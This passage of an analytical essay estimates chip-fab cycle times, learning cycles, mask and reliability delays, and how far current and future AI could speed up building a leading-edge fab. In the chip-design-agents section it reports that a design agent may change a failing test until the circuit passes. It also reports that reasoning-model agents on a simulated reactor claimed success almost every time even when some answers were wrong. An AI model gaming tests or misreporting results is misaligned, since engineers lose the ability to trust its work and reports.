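Here u is the share of time the machine is busy, and V measures how irregular arrivals and processing times are, from 0 for perfectly regular to 1 for completely random. Suppose V is 0.5 and processing takes 40 days. If the machines are busy 80% of the time, X is 3 and the wafer takes 120 days. At 90% it takes 220 days, and at 50% it takes 60. INFICON's *Fab Trade-Offs* likewise explains that idle time keeps a machine out of the range where waits rise steeply. The formula assumes that each arrival is independent of the last. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis, shows in numerical experiments that queues grow longer when short gaps between arrivals tend to cluster. A fab where wafer lots arrive in bunches would therefore have longer waits than these figures suggest.

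A commercial fab has little choice but to keep its expensive machines busy, while a project that needed chips quickly could run them at a lower load. Cutting the load from 80% to 50% would halve the cycle time and reduce output by 37.5%. If the owner wrote off a $30 billion fab over five years, the lost output would be worth about $2.3 billion a year.

Little's law, a basic result about queues, shows a second benefit:

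wafers in the fab = wafers started per day × cycle time in days

A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes 120 days to finish each one has about 80,000 wafers in progress. With the lighter load in the example, it would start 12,500 a month, take 60 days and have 25,000 in progress. INFICON's *Why and How Fabs Should Focus on CT Improvement* notes that engineers then have fewer unfinished wafers to deal with when they change a process. A newly discovered fault would also affect fewer wafers.

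A fab can instead move a few urgent wafers to the front of every queue. FabTime found that these "hot lots" still spend about 1.2 times their processing time in the fab, and longer if there are more than one or two at once. A contributor to the SemiWiki thread *Durations of process steps* described a lot that took around two months on a 5 nm line with the fastest service. At 1.2 times, that implies about 50 days of processing, close to the 40 estimated above. The contributor described paying about $250,000 a day, which comes to about $15 million. Another contributor replied that such prices often serve to discourage requests and do not reflect the real cost.

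Even processing time includes waiting. When a machine handles 25 wafers one after another at two minutes each, the lot takes 50 minutes, but each wafer is processed for only two. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually so that results come back sooner. It promises 50 days for ordinary 2 nm lots and 15 days for urgent ones.

Fifteen days for 80 layers would mean 4.5 hours per layer, slightly below the fastest processing time in the forum estimate. The 15 days are a company's promise, and Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that processing wafers one at a time lowers the output of some tools and may lengthen cycle times. The early evidence is mildly encouraging. According to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025), Rapidus started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and had working transistors 24 days later, on 10 July. Testing transistors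 doesn't require all the wiring layers, so the wafers had probably not gone through the whole process.

### Learning cycles

Engineers improve a process in learning cycles. In each one they run wafers, measure them, find the cause of a fault and change the process. The simplest model of development time is

T = N × (W + A)

where N is the number of cycles that have to follow one another, W the time the wafers take and A the time for analysis and for deciding what to change. The table assumes two weeks for A.

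| Wafer time | Passes a year without analysis | Passes a year with two weeks of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks (slow end of the SIA's 2021 range) | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 120 days (typical at 2 nm, according to Rapidus) | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 14 weeks (fast end of the SIA's 2021 range) | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 50 days (Rapidus's promise) | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| 15 days (Rapidus's promise for urgent lots) | 24 | 13 |

A full pass of 14 to 20 weeks therefore allows about three passes in sequence a year, or nearly four at best. At that pace, faster analysis makes little difference. Wang gives the general formula for speeding up one stage of a sequential project:

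S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the stage's share of the total time and s is how many times faster it becomes. Two weeks of analysis is about 10% of a 134-day cycle, so even instant analysis would speed up development by only 12%. If the wafers took 15 days, analysis would be almost half of the cycle and instant analysis would nearly double the pace. A project would therefore gain most by shortening the wafer time first.

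### When experiments can overlap

Fabs run some experiments through only part of the process. If engineers suspect the lowest wiring layers, they can process only those layers on a test wafer. Five layers at 1.5 days each take about a week. Fabs can also store half-finished wafers for later use. The chipmaker Pericom, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, kept such a stock and could turn it into finished chips in as little as five weeks. Partial runs miss faults caused by interactions between distant steps, such as heat from a late step damaging a transistor made months earlier.

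Engineers can also split a lot and process each group of wafers with different settings. If results worsen steadily on either side of a setting's best value, testing five evenly spaced values in one pass narrows the range containing the best value to a third of its width, and testing 24 narrows it to 8%. Narrowing the range a hundredfold takes five passes with five values but two with 24. This works less well when several settings interact. Ten settings with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, which would fill 41 lots at one wafer per combination.

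The third method is to stagger lots. A fab that starts a new test lot every week gets results every week once the first lot has finished. With a 17-week cycle, 16 other lots are already in progress when the first results arrive. If the first lot has a fault at layer 60 of 80, engineers can still correct the lots that have not reached that layer, but a fault at layer 5 would already be in nearly all of them.

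These methods all raise the number of experiments per year, but they shorten development only when engineers can plan the next experiment without the result of the last. A broken wire can hide a leaking transistor, because the tester gets no signal from a disconnected circuit. Engineers have to repair the wire and run new wafers before they know the leak exists. Such chains of hidden faults determine N, the number of cycles that must happen one after another.

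### How many cycles a new process needs

TSMC has published enough about its 5 nm process for a rough estimate of how fast defects fell. In December 2019 it told a conference that a test chip of about 18 mm² had an average yield of 80%, which implies 1.25 defects per square centimetre under the simple yield formula. In August 2020 it showed customers a curve on which the defect density had fallen to 0.10 to 0.11, about a twelfth of the earlier figure.

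Only two passes of 134 days fit into those eight months, or three if the conference data were already several months old. Defects therefore fell by 56% to 71% per sequential pass, and overlapping lots must have contributed. The comparison is approximate because the defect curve and the test chip may be based on different designs.

Suppose a new process starts at 10 defects per square centimetre, a round number for illustration, and has to reach 0.1. At TSMC's pace this would take four to six passes. A less experienced team that removed 30% of the defects in each pass would need 13. At 134 days each, they would take 4.8 years, and at Rapidus's promised 50 days plus two weeks of analysis, 2.3 years. These estimates are for the second degree of independence, in which a project develops its own process with bought tools. They count from the first working chips and leave out the years of research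 on the transistor itself.

In Arizona, where TSMC copied a finished process, it went from test wafers to volume production in six to eight months, enough time for one full pass and most of a second. Rapidus has allowed 27 to 32 months to go from its first working transistors to volume production. That is enough for 13 to 15 passes at the cycle time it promises, but only six or seven at today's typical cycle time. Its plan therefore depends on either achieving the shorter cycle time or learning about as fast as TSMC.

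### Masks

Mask making delays the first wafers of a design and any that follow a redesign. A multi-beam tool takes roughly ten hours to write an EUV mask. At that rate, one tool would need 33 days to write 80 masks, and ten tools could write them in a little over three days.

Failed masks add to the wait. *Reticles, write time, and the need for speed*, a paper on mask making, says that yield can matter even more than writing time because each failed mask must be written again. In a set of 80 masks, if 80% passed inspection the first time, 16 would need at least one more attempt. The paper adds that designs with several patterning steps may need dedicated writing tools, which lengthens the wait for a full set.

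A fab doesn't need the whole mask set at the start. Wafers reach the last wiring layers months after the first transistor layers, so the mask shop can deliver the masks in order, as long as it stays ahead of the wafers. The wafers take 1.5 days per layer. If a later change affects one layer, the fab needs one new mask. With enough mask-writing tools and blanks, masks probably add a few days to each learning cycle.

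Customers of shared runs also wait for their turn. TSMC has six shared 16 nm runs scheduled for 2026, about two months apart, according to Europractice. A team that misses one, even by a day, waits about two months for the next. For the April 7 nm run, customers had to reserve a place 105 days before the design handover, though they could deliver the final version two days before it. A project with its own fab and mask shop would not be bound by this schedule.

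### Stress tests

Wang distinguishes three kinds of test after fabrication. Engineers first check that the design works, then test each chip for manufacturing defects, and finally test whether the chips will last. The first two depend mainly on people and test machines, while the third takes time because the chips have to age.

In the standard life test, chips run at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A typical qualification uses 77 chips from each of three production lots and accepts no failures. Heat speeds up most of the chemical changes that wear chips out. Engineers estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation:

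acceleration = e^((E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test))

where E is the energy that the ageing process needs, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a common value for E, 0.7 electronvolts, and normal use at 55 °C, the test speeds up ageing 78 times. The 1,000 hours then stand for about nine years of use. For an AI accelerator that runs at 85 °C, they stand for only 13 months.

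Higher voltage shortens the test further. A common model multiplies the acceleration by e^(γ × ΔV), where ΔV is the extra voltage and γ depends on the material. As an illustration with round numbers, if γ were 10 per volt and engineers added 0.2 volts, the chips would age about seven times faster than without the extra voltage, and the test would take about six days.

Engineers can't speed up these tests very far, because too much heat or voltage causes failures that would never happen in normal use, such as the sudden breakdown of an insulator. The estimate also depends on knowing what will wear the chip out. If E were 0.3 electronvolts instead of 0.7, the same 1,000 hours would represent nine months at 55 °C, not nine years. A newcomer with a new manufacturing process and new materials would know these values less well than TSMC does, so it would have more reason to test slowly.

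Testing more chips can shorten a test only for some faults. If failures occur at random, running 2,310 chips for 100 hours gives as much evidence as running 231 chips for 1,000 hours. But if a wire wears out after 800 hours, a 100-hour test won't reveal the fault, however many chips are tested.

The full six weeks need not add to the schedule. Engineers can start testing early chips while they are still improving yield, although a later change to the process may force them to repeat the test. An AI developer that made chips for its own use could install them while testing continued and accept the risk of replacing them.

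### Machines and mirrors

Fabs test new machines before using them on valuable wafers. An etching or deposition chamber also needs seasoning, which means running it without product wafers until its walls have a stable coating. *Durations of process steps* mentions many hours of seasoning after routine maintenance.

Proving that a machine is reliable takes longer. If failures are random, machines must run for a total of 2.3 × M hours without a failure to show with 90% confidence that they average at least M hours between failures. To show an average of 500 hours, one machine would need 48 days and ten machines about five. More machines shorten this test, as long as the toolmaker can build them. They do not shorten tests of parts that wear out slowly, such as an EUV collector, which go faster only if the toolmaker finds a harsher test that damages the part in the same way.

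Polishing an EUV mirror is also slow, because each round depends on the measurement before it. If each round halves the error, going from 0.5 to 0.02 nanometres takes five rounds. Zeiss needs a year to make a High-NA mirror, so if the five rounds fill that year, each takes about ten weeks.

With more polishing and measuring machines, a newcomer could make several mirrors at once, which would protect it against losing one, but it would not get the first mirror any sooner. Shorter queues at the measuring machine would speed up the first mirror, and so would a more accurate ion beam that needed fewer rounds.

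### Sorting the delays

The table groups these delays by what mainly determines their length. "Capacity" means more machines would shorten the wait, and "organisation" means different decisions or working methods would.

| Delay | Rough length | Main cause | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the machines | 40 days per pass | Physics | Smaller lots, single-wafer tools |
| Queues | 73 days per pass | Capacity | Spare machines, priority lots |
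| Transport | 7 days per pass | Capacity | More vehicles, shorter routes |
| Analysis and decisions | Two weeks per pass (assumed) | Organisation | Faster measurement, fewer approvals |
| A full set of masks | 33 days on one writing tool | Capacity | More writing tools, delivery in order |
| Missing a shared 16 nm run | About two months | Organisation | An own fab |
| Life test | Six weeks | Physics | More heat and voltage, within limits |
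| Proof that a machine is reliable | 48 days on one machine | Capacity | More machines |
| High-NA mirror | About a year | Physics | Fewer polishing rounds |

For the inexperienced team that needed 13 passes in sequence, processing would take 520 days, or 1.4 years. Queues and transport would add 2.8 years, and analysis half a year. Physical processing would therefore take up about 30% of the 4.8 years, and the project could avoid much of the rest by keeping spare machines idle and giving its lots priority. If each wafer took 15 days, the 13 passes would take about six months of fab time, but nobody has yet shown that a complete 2 nm wafer can get through a fab that fast.

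Physical waits matter more for a project that makes its own EUV scanners, the third degree of independence. The project would have to finish each mirror and age each collector before it could test the scanner properly, and the scanner would have to print wafers before learning cycles could begin in the project's own fab.

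## What has AI sped up in chipmaking so far?

Chipmakers already use AI to shorten the queues, computing and human decisions that slow chip development. The largest reported gains are in computing, where NVIDIA, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys made one calculation 45 to 60 times faster. Reported gains inside the fab are mostly between 3% and 30%. Nearly all these figures come from simulations or from companies that sell the technology or advice. The steps that got faster are also usually a small part of the schedule.

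### Engineers against algorithms

The most careful experiment comes from the toolmaker Lam Research. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki et al., 2023), engineers and algorithms competed to tune one step, etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, while spending the least on tests. They chose 11 settings, such as gas flows, power and temperature, and a simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. All six measurements had to meet the target, and randomly chosen settings had a 0.003% chance of achieving this. Each test cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch of tests, which Lam based on its real costs.

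Three senior engineers with more than seven years' experience and three junior ones with less than a year took part. The best, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next test. Lam ran three versions 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. The team let one run continue past $105,000, and it eventually cost $739,000.

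The algorithms started without any information about etching, and running enough tests to supply it would have cost too much. Process data are always scarce because each new stack of films on a wafer has few clean measurements, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* explains. Lam therefore had the best engineer narrow the range of settings first, then passed the data to an algorithm. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little guidance, and handing over too late meant paying for the engineer's slow final adjustments. Lam found the best moment by trying five different ones, but a team tuning a real process would have to guess it.

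The money saved hardly matters to an independent project. If a process had 200 such steps (a round number for illustration), tuning them all at $105,000 each would cost $21 million. Halving that would save less than 0.05% of the price of a $25 billion fab.

It is less clear whether the method saves time. The engineers ran four tests per batch on average, while the algorithms ran one. At four tests per batch, the engineer's $105,000 would pay for 21 batches. The combined method's $52,000 would pay for about 10 batches of four tests or 26 single tests, so it may have needed anywhere from half as many batches as the engineer to slightly more.

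Lam said in 2023 that it was building the lessons into its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development*. In a 2024 conference talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, it acknowledged that the simulator is "not precisely predictive", so the savings on real wafers could differ.

### Language models as process engineers

Researchers have since tested agents built on large language models, which choose an experiment, read the result and choose the next one. These models start with some general knowledge of chemistry and physics, which Lam's algorithms lacked. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, tested such agents on a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition. The agents had to find how long each of two gases should flow, without knowing how fast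 the gases reacted.

Agents using OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 needed about 5 to 26 trial runs on average and reported success almost every time, but their answers varied a lot between runs and some were wrong. On a slow-reacting process with a poor starting guess, GPT-5's chosen settings deposited on average only 86% of the film that longer doses would have given. The task was also much easier than Lam's, with two settings instead of 11. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

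### Computing the masks

Light spreads as it passes a mask, so the shapes it prints differ from the shapes on the mask. Software corrects for this by distorting the mask pattern in advance. NVIDIA (2024) said that this calculation could take 30 million hours of processor time for one set of masks. NVIDIA tested its cuLitho software, which runs on graphics processors (GPUs), with TSMC and Synopsys. It reported speedups over ordinary processors (CPUs) of 45 times for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times for masks with only straight edges.

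Most of that gain comes from the GPUs, not from AI. NVIDIA credits generative AI with a further factor of two. The AI proposes a nearly finished mask, which conventional software then corrects.

In June, NVIDIA (2026) gave a much smaller figure for cuLitho at TSMC than the 2024 one, a 20–50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over CPUs at the same cost of ownership. The 2024 figure compares computing speed, while the newer one accounts for equipment cost. GPUs cost far more than the CPUs they replace, which probably explains part of the difference. Both figures are vendor claims, and TSMC has an interest in them because it makes NVIDIA's chips.

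Even the larger gain saves few days. According to *cuLitho* (2026), a reference page that cites NVIDIA's documentation, a mask calculation that used to take two weeks now runs overnight. That is consistent with a 40-fold speedup, which would cut two weeks to about eight hours. If every learning cycle included that two-week calculation, 120 days in the fab and two weeks of analysis, the speedup would shorten the 148-day cycle by about 9%. The saving would be smaller if the project changed only a few masks, or if it computed the masks for later layers while the fab processed the early ones.

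Even with fast computers, engineers still have to write correction rules. These can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a rule that fixes one spot may make another worse. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on a small language model write the rules. The agent could change general settings, add rules for particular shapes, and keep notes on what had worked. After ten trial runs of commercial correction software, the average worst error in the position of a printed edge fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nm on one type of layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm on another.

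Bayesian optimisation barely improved on the starting point in the same test, reaching 17.9 and 21.8 nm. It could only adjust settings that someone had chosen in advance, while the agent could look at a fault and write a new rule for it. Lam's algorithms needed an engineer for that kind of judgement. But Li and colleagues compared their agent only with other automated methods, not with an engineer. They also used 20 small patches of an academic 45 nm design, printed only in simulation.

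A faster simulator may also help. *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Neural Networks Enable Real-Time Semiconductor Manufacturing Optimization* (Guerrero, 2025) reports a neural network that runs 15 times faster than rigorous optical calculations, though its positioning errors were below 1 nm on only 60% of the test patterns. This result also comes from simulation.

### Measuring wafers and running the fab

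Fabs cannot measure every wafer after every step without slowing production. Virtual measurement uses process models and earlier records to estimate some of the missing measurements. Hui Peng Koh, a vice president at the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, told a conference that her company uses virtual measurement for products it makes only a few times a year (*AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward*). The extra data let it train AI systems that monitor for early signs of trouble, sometimes hours or days before a fault would show in the finished product. The conference account gives no figure for the gain.

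A new fab would have the same shortage of data and would also lack the earlier records, so virtual measurement would help it least in its first months, when it has the most faults to find.

TSMC provides the main evidence from a leading-edge fab. NVIDIA said in June that TSMC uses NVIDIA software to analyse hundreds of thousands of process parameters, classify defects and schedule wafers. NVIDIA reported a "significant reduction in process variation" and "notable improvements in fab productivity" but quantified neither. Besides the mask result, the only figure is for chemistry simulations of new materials, which run 50 times faster on average. Faster simulation helps chemists choose a candidate, but the fab still has to qualify it, which can take two to three years for a new resist.

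McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* reports that using AI to check a machine after a breakdown cut downtime by 30%, or about 15 hours per failure, which implies that a typical failure used to stop a machine for about 50 hours. It also reports that AI on the shop floor typically raises equipment throughput by 3–5%. McKinsey sells advice on such projects and does not name the fabs.

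Even a gain that small can shorten the queues. In the earlier example, the cycle time was 120 days when machines were busy 80% of the time. If the machines handled 4% more wafers an hour and the fab started the same number of wafers, they would be busy 77% of the time, and the same formula gives a cycle time of 107 days. Most commercial fabs would probably start more wafers instead, which would raise output and leave the cycle time unchanged.

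### Building the fab and approving changes

McKinsey also describes a fab project in North America that used AI to plan its construction. The software tested sequences of work against the available labour, cranes and materials, and the team found more than 90 improvements. These cut two months, or 10%, from the schedule and 12% from the cost. The savings are presumably relative to the project's own earlier plan, since there was no identical fab built without AI. Two months is about 5% of the 42 to 44 months that TSMC's first Arizona fab took from ground-breaking to volume production.

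Fabs also review every important process change before using it in production, which McKinsey says takes 9 to 12 months. It estimates that AI could cut this by up to 20%, or about two months, by using data from earlier changes to suggest how many wafers to test and what to measure, but this saving has not been measured. A new fab with no customers to protect could also simplify the reviews without AI.

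### Chip design agents

Chip-design software companies sell agents that write and check register-transfer-level code, which describes a circuit's logic before software turns it into a physical layout. Synopsys reports producing checked code up to 50 times faster in a selected workflow, and Cadence reports productivity gains in some early design tasks. Siemens has added agents to its verification software. Wang, who collects these claims, warns against multiplying or comparing the figures because the companies chose different tasks and baselines, and none of them measured the time to a finished chip.

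Writing code faster can slow a project down. An agent can produce more versions than the checking software and engineers can examine, so the work backs up at that stage. It can also misread a requirement and then write tests that repeat the mistake, or change a failing test until the circuit passes. Wang therefore argues for measuring the time until an independent reviewer accepts a change, with the agent unable to alter the acceptance criteria.

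Mistakes that reach the wafer delay a chip project much more than slow coding does. In a 2024 vendor-sponsored survey cited by Wang, respondents said that 14% of chip projects worked on first silicon and 75% ran late. If the other 86% needed at least one more version, each new version meant another pass through the fab, which takes about four months at the leading edge. An AI agent that caught one such mistake would save more time than one that wrote the code in a day instead of a month. Better design tools do little, however, for a project that has a design but no fab.

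### Self-running laboratories

A self-running laboratory lets an algorithm choose each experiment while machines make and measure the samples. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes one that deposits thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The algorithm tuned the temperature, power and flows of argon and oxygen. The researchers then extracted a growth rule from its results. A person who followed the resulting strategy without the algorithm nearly matched the machine's best film after 58 runs.

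The experiment suggests that such a laboratory can produce knowledge engineers can use elsewhere. However, the experiment covered only one film, and a film in a 2 nm chip also has to survive hundreds of later steps and bond well with neighbouring layers. A laboratory could shorten the search for a new material, but processing the wafers needed to test it in a complete chip would still take months.

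### Why the delivery date may not move

Speeding up a step brings the first chips forward only if that step is on the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the project's length. If AI planning helps builders finish a cleanroom two months early, but ASML has promised the scanners for a fixed date, the cleanroom stands empty for two months and production starts no sooner. The table estimates what the reported gains could save if nothing else delayed the project.

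| Step | Reported gain | Baseline | Source of the figure | Possible time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning one etching step | Half the cost | Best of six engineers | Lam Research, in simulation | Unclear |
| Mask computation | 45–60 times faster | The same work on CPUs | NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys | Up to two weeks per set of masks |
| Equipment throughput | 3–5% | Not given | McKinsey | About 13 days per pass |
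| Fab construction | 10% shorter | Probably the earlier plan | McKinsey | Two months |
| Review of process changes | Up to 20% shorter | Reviews of 9–12 months | McKinsey | Up to two months per review |
| Writing and checking circuit code | Up to 50 times faster | A selected workflow | Synopsys | Little, if a design already exists |

The inexperienced team in the earlier example needed 13 sequential passes to perfect its own process. With two weeks of mask computation in each pass, they would take 5.3 years. If the mask and throughput figures both held, and the fab used the extra throughput only to shorten its queues, they would take 4.3 years. Keeping the machines busy only 50% of the time would save more without AI, about 60 days per pass instead of 13.

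## How far could much more capable AI shorten the build?

Today's AI tools save weeks or months on single steps of chipmaking. A much more capable system could do the engineering for a whole project, but researchers disagree about how much time this would save. In an illustrative four-year build with bought tools, doing the engineering ten times as fast would shorten the build by about a third. Shortening it by two-thirds would also require the builders, the toolmakers and the fab to work twice as fast.

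### Why faster engineering might change little

One sceptical estimate comes from an engineer who develops AI models for a large chipmaker's fab in the United States. SEMI expects capacity for chips at 7 nm and below to grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that with an AI doing all digital work at ten times human speed, growth would rise to about 17% to 18% a year over the next two or three years, even if capable humanoid robots arrived as well.

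The argument gives the AI a lot of credit. It could replace process, equipment and yield engineers, find the causes of defects, design fabs and help train technicians. It would still have to wait for the physical work:

- ASML takes four to five months to assemble an EUV scanner, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and its suppliers would need time to expand.
- A new leading-edge process has historically needed one to two years of running wafers and correcting faults.
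- Builders take 18 to 38 months to put up a fab, and the engineer thinks better planning could save three to six of them.
- Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new machines have to run for weeks or months before slow faults appear.

The engineer is 70–80% confident about these bottlenecks but says the growth figure is a guess, and no calculation connects it to the listed delays. The engineer also gives ASML's output as 65 EUV scanners a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is about right, since ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026. At 65 a quarter, scanners would be a much weaker limit.

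The estimate also describes the whole industry, not a single project. Capacity doubles in 5.3 years at 14% annual growth and in a little over four years at 17–18%. A newcomer spends more of its time learning than TSMC does, so AI might shorten its schedule by more than it shortens the industry's doubling time.

### Why physical production might speed up

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects AI to speed up physical work as well, and calls the result an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss three phases. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots build and run factories that produce more robots and factories. Finally, machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for output doubling every week and the limits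 natural resources would set.

The first phase matters most to a project that starts in the next few years, because it needs no robots. An AI watching through a camera could guide an inexperienced fitter through installing a pump and check each connection. If that worked, a builder could use less experienced people to make up for a shortage of skilled workers, which was one of TSMC's problems in Arizona.

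Growth compounds in the second phase. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates the speed of this growth from US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The essay uses them to calculate how long the economy would take to produce a copy of itself if machines did all the work. It concludes that physical output would double roughly every year, whereas doubling now takes decades. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with a physicist, gets the same result even with heavy regulation, but it uses the same method, so the two sources count as one estimate.

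Growth could also accelerate. According to Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Starting from one doubling a year, the number of robots would be doubling weekly in about two years if the growth rate doubles after every doubling, or in about ten years if it doubles after every five.

One reader of that paper argued that Forethought underestimates the shortest possible doubling time for a solar-powered factory, because its panels must first generate the energy needed to make their replacements. Another thought a superintelligence should learn faster than the paper assumes. This reader wrote that people have needed 1 to 2.5 doublings of production to halve the cost of most hardware, but only 0.2 doublings for computer chips.

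Doubling the world's capital every year would be demanding even if people reinvested everything they produced. The default values in *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, are $450 trillion for the world's capital, about $105 trillion for yearly output and 6.5% for yearly depreciation. With full reinvestment, capital would grow by about 17% a year and double in four and a half years. For it to double every year, the economy would have to produce between four and five times as much from each dollar of capital. Running factories day and night could close part of that gap, and building cheaper structures that don't need to last could close more of it.

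Fabs have less room for such gains, because their machines already run day and night and they employ few people relative to their cost. A fab with 3,000 to 6,000 staff, at an illustrative $150,000 each, would pay them $0.5 billion to $0.9 billion a year. Writing off a $30 billion fab over five years costs $6 billion a year. Free labour would therefore cut the fab's own costs by only 7–13%. It could do much more for the suppliers that build the fab's tools and parts, where people do much of the work.

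*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth, including production bottlenecks and regulation, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible but that high confidence is unwarranted. It lists physical bottlenecks among the open questions, and nobody has settled that question since.

### What GATE assumes about expanding computing power

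*GATE* models bottlenecks as higher costs with the formula given earlier. The faster computing power expands, the more expensive each unit becomes. The paper justifies a steep increase partly on the grounds that a fab takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. Recent leading-edge projects have taken about twice as long from ground-breaking to volume production.

It also assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year. Growing the stock by 14% in a year therefore requires adding 44% of the existing stock, and doubling it requires adding 130%. The formula's exponent, which is 4 by default and has a plausible range of 3 to 5, determines how steeply costs rise. At 4, each unit costs about five times as much when the stock doubles in a year as when it grows by 14%. The multiple is almost three at an exponent of 3 and about nine at 5.

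For a single project, this approach is too optimistic because the formula contains no minimum construction time, so a rich enough buyer can have any amount of computing power at once. It is also too pessimistic because the exponent stays the same however capable AI becomes, unless the user changes it, so AI that ran fabs better or built them faster would not make expansion cheaper. Epoch AI also notes that the model does not distinguish manual from mental tasks, though AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world.

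A separate limit on waste heat caps useful computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. That is about seven quadrillion times what one NVIDIA H100 can do in that time, so the limit does not constrain a project that needs a few million accelerators.

In the same model, better software could reduce the need for new fabs because it improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only new ones. Epoch AI's starting values assume that software efficiency improves by 70% a year and hardware efficiency by 27.5%. If those rates held for four years, the same chips would do about eight times as much useful work by the time a new fab opened. The new fab's chips would also have to compete with hardware that was 2.6 times as efficient for its price as what was on sale when construction began.

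### An illustrative critical path

A simple calculation puts both sides of the dispute on the same scale. It uses round numbers and does not describe any real project. Suppose a newcomer with bought tools and a licensed process needs 48 months from ground-breaking to volume production, which lies between TSMC's time in Arizona and Rapidus's plan. For 30 of those months the project is waiting for physical work, such as construction, tool deliveries and wafers moving through the fab. For the other 18 it is waiting for engineers. Then

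months = 30/p + 18/e

where p and e are how many times faster the physical work and the engineering become.

The last column of the table relates build time to the claim that output could double every year. If capacity doubles yearly and each fab takes T years to build, owners must always have (2^T − 1) times the existing capacity under construction.

| Case | Months | Capacity under construction if total capacity doubled yearly |
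|---|---|---|
| No speedup | 48 | 15 times the existing capacity |
| Engineering 10 times faster | 32 | 5.3 times |
| Engineering instant | 30 | 4.7 times |
| Physical work twice as fast, engineering unchanged | 33 | 5.7 times |
| Physical work twice as fast, engineering 10 times faster | 17 | 1.6 times |

Doubling the speed of the physical work saves almost as much time as speeding up the engineering tenfold. Once the engineering is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves less than two months. A project with excellent AI would then do best to spend on spare machines, extra building crews and early tool orders. Some of these measures, such as keeping spare machines idle to shorten queues, don't need AI.

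The split between 30 and 18 months is the weakest part of the calculation. Engineers already do much of their work while builders pour concrete, and speeding up that part doesn't shorten the build. If engineering held up the project for only 9 of the 48 months, a tenfold speedup would still leave about 40 months. The sceptical engineer's guess of a 20–30% gain from tenfold faster engineering similarly corresponds to 9 to 12 months of engineering in a 48-month build, assuming that growth rises in proportion to building speed.

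Doubling capacity every year looks out of reach with today's build times, because the industry would need to have 15 times its existing capacity under construction. Even if each fab took 17 months to build, the industry would need to be building more capacity than it already had. A single project could still finish in 17 months if it could get the tools, whatever the rest of the industry did.

### A second hypothetical calculation

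Wang made a similar calculation for a chip project, from the first specification to a qualified chip, with AI that might exist between 2027 and 2031. He chose both the share of time that each stage takes and how much faster it becomes. The time that remains is

R = 0.03 + Σ (share / speedup)

where 0.03 is the extra time spent on keeping records and approving the AI's work.

| Stage | Share of time | Conservative speedup | Central speedup | Stretch speedup |
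|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and circuit code | 15% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Fabrication and assembly | 20% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Testing and qualification of finished chips | 10% | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| **Time saved, whole project** | | **14%** | **32%** | **50%** |

Wang calls these figures conditional scenarios, not forecasts. For a reusable circuit block, which involves no fabrication, he gets savings of 21%, 45% and 67%. The two sets of results differ because of the physical stages.

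A project that already has a chip design can save time only in the last two stages. Together, these stages shorten by 2%, 7% or 17% in the three scenarios. The savings are small because Wang assumes that fabrication speeds up by 10% at most, so they aren't evidence that the speedup would be that limited. If fabrication ran twice as fast in the stretch scenario, the last two stages would take 44% less time.

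### Can AI reduce the number of passes through the fab?

AI may help a newcomer most by reducing the number of times it has to run wafers through the fab. In the earlier example, an inexperienced team developing its own process needed 13 sequential passes, which took 4.8 years. Instant analysis would save the team about half a year. At TSMC's pace on its 5 nm process, the same improvement would take four to six passes, or 1.5 to 2.2 years. An AI that chose experiments as well as TSMC's engineers did would therefore save about three years, even if each wafer still took 120 days.

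One way to cut passes is to find faults in simulation. The sceptical engineer doubts that this can work, because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 and no model covers all such interactions. Sensors may miss the signal that would reveal the cause, and some faults appear only when a fab runs a thousand wafers a day. The engineer's objection about quantum effects is weaker, since transistor simulators already include them. Contamination and worn parts are harder to simulate because they differ from one fab to the next.

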